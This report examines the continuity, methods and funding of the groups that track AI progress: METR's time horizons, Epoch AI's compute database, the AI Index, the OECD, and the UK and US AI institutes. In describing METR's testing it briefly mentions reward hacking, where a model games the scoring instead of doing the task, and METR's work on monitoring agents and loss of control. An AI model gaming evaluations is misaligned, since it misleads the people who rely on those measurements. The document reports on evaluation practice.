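# Continuity, funding and model access of the organisations that track AI progress

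## What is a long-running AI series, and who keeps the main ones?

People outside the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) follow its progress largely through a small number of repeated measurements. These include how long a task the newest models can finish on their own, how much computing went into training them, and how many AI-related accidents or new laws there are each year. In this report, a *series* is a measurement of the same quantity repeated over time by a comparable method. A *tracker* is an organisation that produces or compiles such series and publishes them. The six that matter most here are Epoch AI and METR, two American nonprofits; the AI Index at Stanford University; the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris; the UK AI Security Institute; and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI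 Index started in 2017 and the other five between 2020 and 2023.

To measure the pace of AI progress, testers need many results obtained in much the same way, not a single result for a single model. Interrupting a series therefore loses more than the results missed in the gap, because anyone who starts again with different tasks or definitions may wait years for the new results to form a trend.

### Two examples

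METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is best known for its *time horizon*. It keeps a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, together with the time that each one takes a skilled person. It lets an AI model attempt all of them and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through one half. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the fitted chance of success is

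p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the work and not the model's stamina, since models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. When METR (2026) rebuilt the series in January 2026, it put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model of late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

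Epoch AI compiles its series on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, from documents instead of tests. Its public database covers more than 3,500 models, the earliest from 1950. If a developer has published a model's compute, Epoch uses that figure. Otherwise, it estimates compute in two main ways. The first is to count operations. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. The second is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the developer probably achieved. If neither method is possible, Epoch can infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark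 scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

These estimates can be indirect. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI estimates training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations and hardware use at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. It based the hardware figure on known details of the earlier Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up training.

METR must run a model to add it to its horizon series. Epoch can add a model to its compute series even if nobody outside the developer has used it, as long as enough information about it is public. A developer can provide either access or information while withholding the other.

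### What each new data point takes

METR allows at least one to two weeks to test each model. Staff first set up access and find out how the model behaves. They try it on a small development set to choose the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. In the main test, the model makes six independent attempts at each task, roughly a thousand runs in total. In theory these take about a day, but staff have to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Several reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking (a model gaming the scoring instead of doing the work) and rescore them where they find it. Each run also uses computing that somebody has to pay for or that a developer provides as free model use.

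Timing people is harder to scale. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, has them attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This took little work when the best models could manage only tasks of a few minutes. They now manage tasks of many hours, and timing three people on one 16-hour task takes 48 hours of professional work. The January 2026 rebuild raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest, so it had the least human data for the long tasks that measure the newest models.

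METR's task set did not last long either. Most of the tasks had taken its contractors eight hours or less, and in a February progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) already wrote of needing to build longer ones as models improved. By May it had labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. New, harder tasks followed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, used them and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Someone has to keep paying for new tasks just so the series can continue to measure what it is meant to measure.

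Which models an organisation adds to its series also depends on staff time. In the summer of 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all recent releases from major developers, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

Epoch's main expenses are finding models and judging the evidence about them. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Major models should appear within two weeks of release. Each entry includes notes on how Epoch arrived at the numbers and one of three confidence grades. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction. The top of a speculative entry's range is therefore 900 times the bottom. Epoch can nearly always produce some number for an important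 model, but disclosure narrows the range. This matters more than it used to because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer state parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

Finally, a series needs a host that preserves the method, or at least records each change to it. When METR rebuilt its task suite, for example, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models already on the chart. Of the others, some were no longer publicly available, some, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. For the years before 2023, METR joined the old estimates to the new ones.

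The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes most of this to the new mix of tasks and to random noise, and calls the result a slight change in the quantity it is estimating. Whether two methods are comparable is therefore a matter of degree. Without the old results, the old code and continued access to some of the models, the January team could not have said how much of the faster trend came from the models and how much from the tasks.

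Epoch AI's revisions are smaller and more frequent. Its *Changelog* records, among other things, a clarified rule for what counts as a frontier model and a new formula for the power that older training runs drew. Without such a log, later users of the data could easily mistake a change of definition for a real change in AI.

### Producers and compilers

Producers, such as METR, make measurements themselves. The British and American institutes are also producers when they test models. Compilers, such as the AI Index and most of the OECD's observatory, gather measurements that others have made, check them and present them together. Epoch does both. It estimates compute and runs some benchmarks, but its benchmarking pages also include scores that developers and third parties report. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks into a single scale,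 using at least four scores per model.

If a compiler closes, readers lose an editor and a convenient place to look, but the underlying numbers still appear elsewhere, whereas a producer's series ends when it closes unless another group can rebuild the method. Compilers are usually better known, so a reader who sees a figure under Stanford's name may not know that future updates depend on a much smaller organisation.

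### The six trackers

**Epoch AI** says it was founded in 2021. It first worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and contracts for a project that is not a legal entity, and became an independent nonprofit in early 2025. Its report on 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 21 full-time staff and a board of four: Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Maria de la Lama and Jaime Sevilla, who is also the director.

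Besides the model database, Epoch AI publishes the Capabilities Index, launched in October 2025, and a growing set of "explorers" on hardware. One uses satellite images and permits to track the construction of large data centres. Others estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns them, and in September Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added an estimate of how much computing the largest developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI also publishes shorter pieces, called *Data Insights*, nearly every week, with 38 in 2025. Its data is unusually open. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers the whole database as a spreadsheet file, updated daily, under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it with credit.

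**METR** began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its current name in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, contributed to the November 2026 update. METR says its purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. The time horizon is only one of its products. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June is mostly about the first Frontier Risk Report, for which four developers let METR examine models they use internally and have not released. This kind of work draws on the same people who maintain the public series.

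METR publishes new time horizons irregularly. It logged 15 additions between March 2025 and May 2026, about one a month, but two came a day apart and another gap lasted ten weeks. It also logs its mistakes, such as a statistical error it corrected in March 2026.

METR publishes its analysis code and run results, and outsiders use them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a human takes. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

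In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how long humans took on METR's tasks. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and including the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. It could also change if METR had given the harder tasks to its stronger contractors, but the writer had to ask METR for the data to check this. Anyone can re-examine the existing data points using the public results, but outsiders cannot add new ones because METR keeps some of its tasks private. Even a model's host must agree to retain no data from the runs.

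**The AI Index** is the oldest of the six. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project at Stanford, and now belongs to the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). HAI calls it an independent initiative, but it is not a separate legal entity. A steering committee of academics and people from industry oversees it, with Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault as co-chairs. Sha Sajadieh leads the work and edits the report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* lists nine editions, one for every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2020, when publication moved from the end of the year to the spring.

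Each annual report gathers figures on research, technical performance, the economy, education, policy and public opinion. Epoch, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, Quid, Zeki and McKinsey supplied data for the 2026 edition. Most are companies that collect the data for their own business. The public can download the data behind the charts, but the report's licence forbids altered versions. A successor could therefore reprint an old edition but would need Stanford's permission to issue a revised one.

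**The OECD** is an intergovernmental organisation whose permanent staff run its AI trackers as part of their work. Its AI Policy Observatory went online in February 2020, nine months after governments adopted the OECD AI Principles, a set of non-binding standards. The observatory keeps a database of national AI policies and charts of investment, research and skills. The charts rely on data from outside suppliers such as Preqin, which sells data on private investment, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. Visitors can browse the results freely, but the OECD cannot give away the commercial suppliers' raw data.

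In November 2023 the OECD added an incident monitor. Software scans news reports worldwide, groups articles about the same event, and classifies each event as an incident, in which AI contributed to harm, or a hazard, in which it could have. The monitor updates continuously at low cost, but its count rises when journalists write more about AI, even if AI does no more harm.

The OECD's capability indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025, rate AI on five-level scales for nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction and manipulation of objects. The top level corresponds to full human performance. Experts assign the ratings from published evidence. The ratings are easier for policymakers to read than a benchmark score, but because each scale has only five levels, AI can improve for years without moving up a level.

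The OECD has also taken in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which fifteen founding members, led by Canada and France, launched in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on applied projects. The OECD already hosted its secretariat, and in July 2024 the two announced a single partnership of 44 countries within the OECD. Members of the older partnership that do not belong to the OECD, such as India, take part as equals.

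**The UK AI Security Institute** is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up in 2023 under another name. Its first chair was the investor Ian Hogarth. It has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, and after two years of testing it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of the trends. One trend was that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every eight months. The institute took this method from METR, but it uses expert estimates of task length instead of timing people.

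The report gives combined results and deliberately does not rank particular models or developers. It also leaves out the details of high-risk tasks so that they cannot help anyone misuse a model. Outsiders can read the trend but cannot recompute it the way Fithian recomputed METR's. The institute shares its tools much more freely. Inspect, its software for running AI tests, is open source and widely used.

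**CAISI** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of May 2026, its director is Chris Fall and it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remain unreleased. CAISI publishes only some of this work, usually as a report on one developer's models, such as the September 2025 comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. It barely meets the definition of a tracker given above. It may well hold a longer run of comparable results on pre-release models than any nonprofit does, but results that stay inside government cannot serve as a public series or replace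 one that stopped.

### How the figures travel

Among these organisations, the most data passes from Epoch to Stanford. In the opening chapter of the 2026 AI Index, twenty charts name Epoch as their only source. They include the number of notable models by country and by company, the growth of training compute, chip performance and the world's total stock of AI computing. The model counts also use Epoch's definition of "notable", which covers models that advanced the state of the art, received over 1,000 citations, were widely used or had historical importance. Stanford used a snapshot of Epoch's database that it dates to 22 April 2026, and it warns that yearly totals may differ from those in the previous edition because Epoch keeps adding old models as well as new ones.

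One of the twenty charts gives the power capacity of the world's AI data centres, and its latest figure is 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. This is estimated from chip sales, not metered, and Epoch infers the sales from company revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. The chips' rated power comes to 11.8 gigawatts, which is multiplied by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and everything else in the building. The AI Index included the chart's figure in its list of top takeaways, with a comparison to the peak demand of New York state, and the press took it from there. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* presents it as Stanford's. If the multiplier had been 2, all of these publications would have printed about 23.6 gigawatts, and those repeating the chart's figure would have had no independent figure to check it against.

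The same article also cites Epoch as an independent analysis that puts the emissions from training Grok 4 even higher than Stanford does. Stanford's AI Index gives 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Epoch gives about 150,000. But Stanford's section on energy draws on Epoch's data about individual models, so the two calculations share some inputs and differ in their assumptions. Readers who count them as two separate sources will overestimate how much independent evidence there is.

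The organisations also share methods and software. The British institute borrowed METR's way of measuring task length, and in the January 2026 rebuild METR moved its tests from its in-house system to the institute's Inspect software. To check how the move affected the series, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old system, although METR judged the software to be a small part of the overall change. METR no longer has to maintain its own system, but it now has a stake in whether the institute, a government body, continues to maintain Inspect. Because the code is open, others could take it over.

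Epoch and METR jointly built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR funded the work and used the results in its Frontier Risk Report. Epoch has also sold data analyses to the AI Index, and advice to the UK institute and the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI regulation. METR gives the EU AI Office technical assistance.

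The trackers also draw on the same few experts. Ajeya Cotra, a member of Epoch's board at the start of 2026, is on METR's technical staff. So is Jean-Stanislas Denain, whom the 2026 AI Index thanks for supplying Epoch's data. The AI Index lists the OECD as a second affiliation for Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who sits on the Index's steering committee. Such overlaps help methods spread and make it likelier that someone could take over a series if its keeper stopped, but they also mean that one organisation can lose staff when another recruits.

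If Epoch stopped work tomorrow, its existing data would survive, because anyone may copy the database and many people presumably have. But the next AI Index's charts of models, compute and chips would end at the last snapshot unless Stanford hired people to make the estimates or found another supplier. That supplier would have to reproduce thousands of judgements about which models count and how much computing each one took. The International Energy Agency and economists at the US Federal Reserve, who have also cited Epoch's work, would need another source of updates too.

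A much milder change could do harm that is harder to notice. Epoch plans to prioritise the most advanced models in 2026 and give the rest less attention, which is a reasonable use of 21 people. But the AI Index counts notable models by country, and the totals are small: 59 for the United States in 2025, 35 for China, 8 for South Korea and 1 each for Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If Epoch covers fewer of the less advanced models, some of those countries could disappear from the count even if they build as many models as before.

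## Who pays the nonprofit and university trackers, and for how long?

The number of models Epoch can cover depends on how many people it can pay, and nearly all of its donations have come from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). METR has many more donors. The AI Index is backed by a university and names its supporters, but doesn't say how much they give. For all three, it is easier to find out where the money comes from than how long it will last.

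### Epoch AI and its main donor

Epoch AI's *Funders* is a public list of the donations of $70,000 or more that the organisation has received. In November 2026 the totals by donor were:

| Donor | Stated total | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | nine grants, 2022 to 2026 | mostly general support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | May and October 2026 | general support |
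| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | January 2025 | general support |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | January 2025 | general support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | January 2025 | pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | September 2024 and 2025 | tracking biological AI models |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | December 2025 | robotics research |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | March 2023 | general support |
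| Schmidt Sciences | not stated | December 2025 | pilot for a set of open mathematics problems |

The stated amounts total about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, or 96%. One grant of $22,732,096, dated October 2026, makes up 45% of the total. Without that grant, Coefficient's share would still be 92%, so Epoch depended heavily on Coefficient before it too.

Most of Coefficient's money is *general support*, which Epoch may spend as it chooses. Three of the nine grants have a stated purpose: $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing, and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Together they are about 7% of what Coefficient has given Epoch.

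The 96% is a share of listed donations, which exclude smaller gifts, the unknown sum from Schmidt Sciences and all paid work. Epoch has sold research, model evaluations or advice to clients including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. It names these clients but doesn't say how much they paid, and it may omit contracts under $30,000.

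Coefficient's share would fall below 80% only if the unlisted income came to almost $10 million, which seems unlikely for an organisation that spent $5 million in 2025. Epoch AI says it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators that year. The listed donations dated 2025 add up to nearly $10 million, which would leave about $350,000 for thirteen commissioned projects, the Schmidt grant and all the small gifts. That looks too low. Epoch may have counted part of a large grant in a different year, in which case the two figures cannot be used to work out what the contracts earned.

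Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants for contract work, so that it does not subsidise its clients. It puts any profit into its own work, mainly public research, so a contract can help pay for a public series that the client has no interest in. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. This reserve would lose value if AI companies did badly.

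### How long Epoch's money might last

Epoch does not say how long the October 2026 grant lasts, but the term of one earlier grant is public. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) records $4,132,488 over two years, given on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures dates the award to February 2025 and Epoch dates it to April 2024. On either date, Epoch received its next general grant, of $8.5 million, before the two years were over. By Epoch's dates, consecutive general grants from Coefficient have never been more than eighteen months apart.

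The $22.7 million grant would last Epoch about four and a half years at its 2025 rate of spending, but that spending rose by 70% in 2025. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach $8.5 million in 2026 and about $14.5 million in 2027. The grant would then run out in the spring of 2028 if Epoch started drawing on it in January 2027 and had no other income. Epoch probably also has some reserves, since it raised about twice what it spent in 2025. How long the grant lasts therefore depends mostly on how fast Epoch decides to grow.

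Epoch tried to raise money more widely. In January 2026 it was seeking $3 million and said it could make good use of another $10 million. It lists $26.7 million in donations for 2026, about twice the combined $13 million, but Coefficient gave 98% of it. The only other donor listed for the year is the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Coefficient uses Epoch's data in its own work, which makes it less likely to stop funding Epoch. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient's work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch that Coefficient's grantmaking strategy depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and that it often takes numbers for this question from Epoch's reports. But Coefficient could change its strategy or need different data, and no other donor on the list has given even 2% as much.

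### METR's longer list

METR also depends on donations and names more than a dozen sources. They include foundations such as Pew, Packard, Sijbrandij and Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden, the UK AI Security Institute, and individuals such as Dylan Field, a co-founder of the design company Figma. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but it adds that there are "many others". The list gives no amounts, so nobody can tell from it whether one donor provides most of the money.

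In October 2024, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* that it would receive about $17 million, out of roughly $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND. The Audacious Project is based at TED, the nonprofit known for its talks. It brings together donors such as the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, so a single award can combine money from several of them. But it picks a new group of recipients every year, which suggests that METR should not count on a second award.

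The money was for developing ways to assess how well AI systems act as autonomous agents, and for helping companies and governments run such tests. METR first published time horizons five months later. The announcement did not mention them, and a donor could hardly have asked for them in advance, but the purpose was broad enough to cover them.

ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filings, shows revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million for 2024. The $17 million Audacious award is larger than that year's revenue, so METR must have counted at least part of it in other years. At the 2024 rate of spending, the award would pay for about two years of work, and the year's surplus of $5.4 million for about eight months.

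METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) told supporters that each of the organisation's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total of about $15 million is nearly double what METR spent in 2024. The three lines are research on capabilities (including the time horizon), risk assessments of whole companies, and methods for monitoring AI agents.

A small part of METR's income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. AI developers also give METR free tokens, which it uses to run their models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and describes the free tokens as significant, but it does not publish their value. For comparison, Coefficient's July 2026 grant gave Epoch $600,000 for computing alone. If the free tokens stopped, METR would have to pay for about a thousand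 runs per model. It can't use the tokens to pay staff or to measure how long people take on new tasks.

### Why METR turns some donors away

METR once took donations from people who work at AI companies. In *FYI*, a 2025 fundraising post, METR said it was open to such donations under certain conditions, including that they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. It listed such donations and free access to models as examples of conflicting incentives.

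The rule is now much stricter. According to METR's *Why donate?*, METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could still give through a charitable fund that holds the money and pays it out on the donor's advice, as wealthy people often do.

METR gives no reason for the change on that page. One plausible reason is that its work has changed. When METR mainly measured what a single model could do, a donation from a company employee created a fairly distant conflict of interest. METR now also assesses whether companies are in danger of losing control of their AI agents, and employees who hold shares could lose money if the findings are bad. Based on METR's 2024 revenue, the old limit of one half would have allowed up to $6.8 million a year from company staff.

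The new rule means METR loses donations from people at these companies. They are among the most likely to understand its work, and many can afford to give. METR hasn't said how much it used to receive from them, so the loss could be large or trivial. Epoch lists no comparable ban, and it does contract work for the companies themselves.

Large awards can also put off small donors. Someone who replied to the 2025 post praised METR but thought it was probably not the best choice for individuals. They took the Audacious award as a sign that METR could raise money from big funders, and argued that individuals could do more for organisations that many grantmakers are not allowed to support. This is sensible advice for each donor, but if many follow it, a tracker that wins a large grant may lose some of the smaller donors it will need when the grant ends.

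### The AI Index and Stanford

The AI Index doesn't publish a budget. Stanford HAI says it relies on philanthropic support, and it invites unrestricted gifts to the institute, including for the Index. When donors give to the institute as a whole, the institute decides how much the Index gets.

The 2026 report shows the Index's supporting partners only as logos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024) names that year's partners as Google, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and the data company Quid. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), an outside summary, lists the same five for 2026, plus the Indian technology company Infosys. The summary contains at least one copying error elsewhere, so its list, including the addition of Infosys, is less certain than the 2024 one.

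Stanford does not say what each partner contributes. Quid also supplies data, so some of its support may be in kind. Open Philanthropy recommended $78,000 for the Index in September 2021 (*Stanford University — AI Index*, 2021). Its October 2026 grant to Epoch was about 290 times as large.

The difference is partly because the Index doesn't have to pay for much of the work itself. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI lists a lead editor, a research manager, three affiliated researchers and two students. Outside organisations supply much of the data, and Schmidt Sciences collaborated on the science chapter. The university gives the Index a permanent legal home and can keep it going when people leave. For example, Sha Sajadieh has taken over from Nestor Maslej, who led the 2025 edition and is still an affiliated researcher.

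The Index appears to have a broader base of support than Epoch, but Epoch supplies twenty charts in the Index's opening chapter and gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient. If Coefficient stopped giving to both, Stanford could probably replace Coefficient's contribution to the Index but would have much more trouble replacing Epoch as a supplier.

### Short grants and long series

A ten-year series usually needs several grants in a row. Suppose one donor pays for all of it and has a 90% chance of renewing each grant. With one-year grants, the series needs nine renewals, and the chance of getting all of them is 0.9^9, or about 39%. With two-year grants, it needs four renewals and the chance is about 66%. With five-year grants, it needs one renewal and the chance is 90%.

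These numbers are illustrative. A donor's plans are harder to predict five years ahead than one, so the 90% is probably too high for the longest grants. The calculation also assumes that any refusal ends the tracker, whereas a tracker with savings would have time to look for another donor. Even so, a tracker can't responsibly promise a contractor or a new employee five years of work with a two-year grant.

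A tracker with several donors is less likely to lose all its funding at once than a tracker with one, but more likely to lose a donor and have to make cuts or find a replacement. Suppose four donors each pay a quarter of the costs, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four leave in the same year is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one leaves is 34%. In practice, donors' decisions are not independent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both METR and Epoch, for instance, and a slump in technology shares could hit several donors together. A large funder can also disappear suddenly, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022.

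The purpose of a grant matters as well as its length. Project money suits work with a clear end, such as building a benchmark, but benchmarks need upkeep. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch. Coefficient then paid $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Epoch's work with OpenAI in 2026 includes an audit of the FrontierMath data. The data centre tracker may have the same problem. Its $2.74 million grant pays for a public series that readers will expect to continue after the money runs out, and Epoch will then need another project grant or general support to maintain it.

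General support, which comes with no restrictions on its use, can pay for routine work on a series, such as correcting old entries, maintaining software, and adding models that no client has asked about. METR receives some of this money from the public through every.org, a donation platform that collects individual gifts and passes them on in batches.

But general support protects the organisation more than any particular series. Epoch can use it to follow the most advanced models more closely and the rest less, as it planned to do in 2026, and METR can move people from time horizons to risk assessments. A grant tied to one series makes such changes harder while it lasts. Yet both changes may be good decisions, and a donor who insisted on an unchanged series could be paying for measurements that are no longer very informative. For a measurement that many others rely on, the safest mix is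 probably a long grant for basic upkeep and general support for everything else.

### Competing with company salaries

The trackers' largest long-term expense may be skilled staff. In its 2025 fundraising post, METR said that growing its team was the central constraint on doing more and better research, and that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, especially given how fast pay at AI companies was rising. To judge those companies' safety arguments, METR needs people who understand how the newest models are trained, and the companies want to hire the same people.

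METR promises on its *Careers* page that base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI companies. It also matches employees' retirement contributions in full, up to 8% of salary. The promise of competitive pay covers only base salary, and companies can add shares that may become very valuable, which a nonprofit can't do. METR still attracts people from these companies, such as the economist Tom Cunningham, who came from OpenAI in 2025.

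Epoch seems to run on less. Its 2025 spending, including salaries, contractors, computing and all other costs, works out at about $240,000 for each of the 21 full-time staff it had at the end of the year.

Rising pay also makes a long grant worth less each year. If a donor promises the same sum every year and the cost of each employee rises by 15% a year, the grant will pay for about a third fewer people in the fourth year than in the first. A tracker could ask for payments that rise with salaries, or save some of the money for later years. Otherwise it has to raise more every year to keep the same team.

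A tracker's results may shift after an experienced person leaves, even if it has enough money and never misses an update. Epoch's notes and METR's published code preserve only part of the judgement that goes into a series, and a new employee needs time to learn the rest.

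## Is government money steadier?

A government tracker doesn't have to find a new donor every two or three years, and it can be much larger than a nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute's annual budget is roughly ten times what METR spent in 2024. But even when a tracker's budget is secure, ministers can rename it, move it, change its tasks or decide how much the public sees. The clearest example is CAISI, which stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026 although it still had funding.

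### The UK institute's budget

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, backed by "long-term resourcing commitments" that it doesn't detail. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. It can also award more than £15 million in grants to other organisations, and it is one of the donors to METR, a nonprofit in California, so a deep cut to the institute's budget could also reduce METR's funding.

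In Britain, the Treasury agrees a total budget with each department in a spending review, and the department's ministers then divide it up. The review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets up to the financial year 2028–29, beyond the end of the two-year grant Epoch received in 2025. But the settlement doesn't oblige the Treasury or the department to spend a particular sum on the institute, and the next review, due in 2027, can replace the budgets for the later years.

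In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), set out how its work would be divided among other ministries. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The break-up led to an urgent question in the House of Lords, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the government was under pressure to clarify its funding for AI and science. At the end of November the institute's website still named the old department as its host.

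Three months later, on 24 October, ahead of the Budget, the finance minister announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems, do research and work on technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years the money covers. If the existing £66 million a year continues and the new money covers three years, the institute will have about £106 million a year. If the new money covers one year, the institute will have £186 million that year, and its funding may then drop steeply. The Treasury also made no promise about any particular series.

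Still, the institute's funding has held up well. It began under a Conservative government in 2023, continued under two Labour prime ministers, lost its host department, and ended up with more funding than before. No nonprofit tracker has faced comparable upheaval, so it is hard to say whether one would have done as well.

The institute has no law of its own to protect it, though. The prime minister only had to announce the move, and a future one could merge the institute into another body or close it in the same way. In *Guardrails for growth*, a November report on AI safety, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) wrote that the institute is not a regulator and has so far depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talented people. The committee wants the government to protect and strengthen both.

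### CAISI's budget and legal basis

The American centre is far smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is a ceiling, not a guaranteed sum, and only a little more than METR's 2024 expenses of $8.2 million. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still put the allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

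At Epoch's average cost of about $240,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for around 40 people. That is only a rough guide to CAISI's size, since the two organisations pay differently and buy different things. The $10 million also understates CAISI's resources. NIST describes a TRAINS Taskforce that brings together specialists from several agencies, and evaluators from across government can take part in CAISI's tests. Most of their salaries presumably come from other budgets.

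CAISI also has no statute of its own. The Commerce Department set it up by executive decision in 2023, so a later commerce secretary can reorganise it. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, would establish the centre permanently in federal law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

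An authorisation lets the committees that write the annual spending bills provide up to a set amount for a purpose, but they can provide less or nothing. So even if Obernolte's bill became law, CAISI would still have to secure its funding every year. It would, however, gain a legal right to exist and a list of duties that a secretary could not drop without going back to Congress.

Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. Roll Call reported that he offered one amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year and another to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody could yet know how much money CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher sum but didn't want funding to endanger the bill. The two parties agreed that the centre should exist but left its budget for later.

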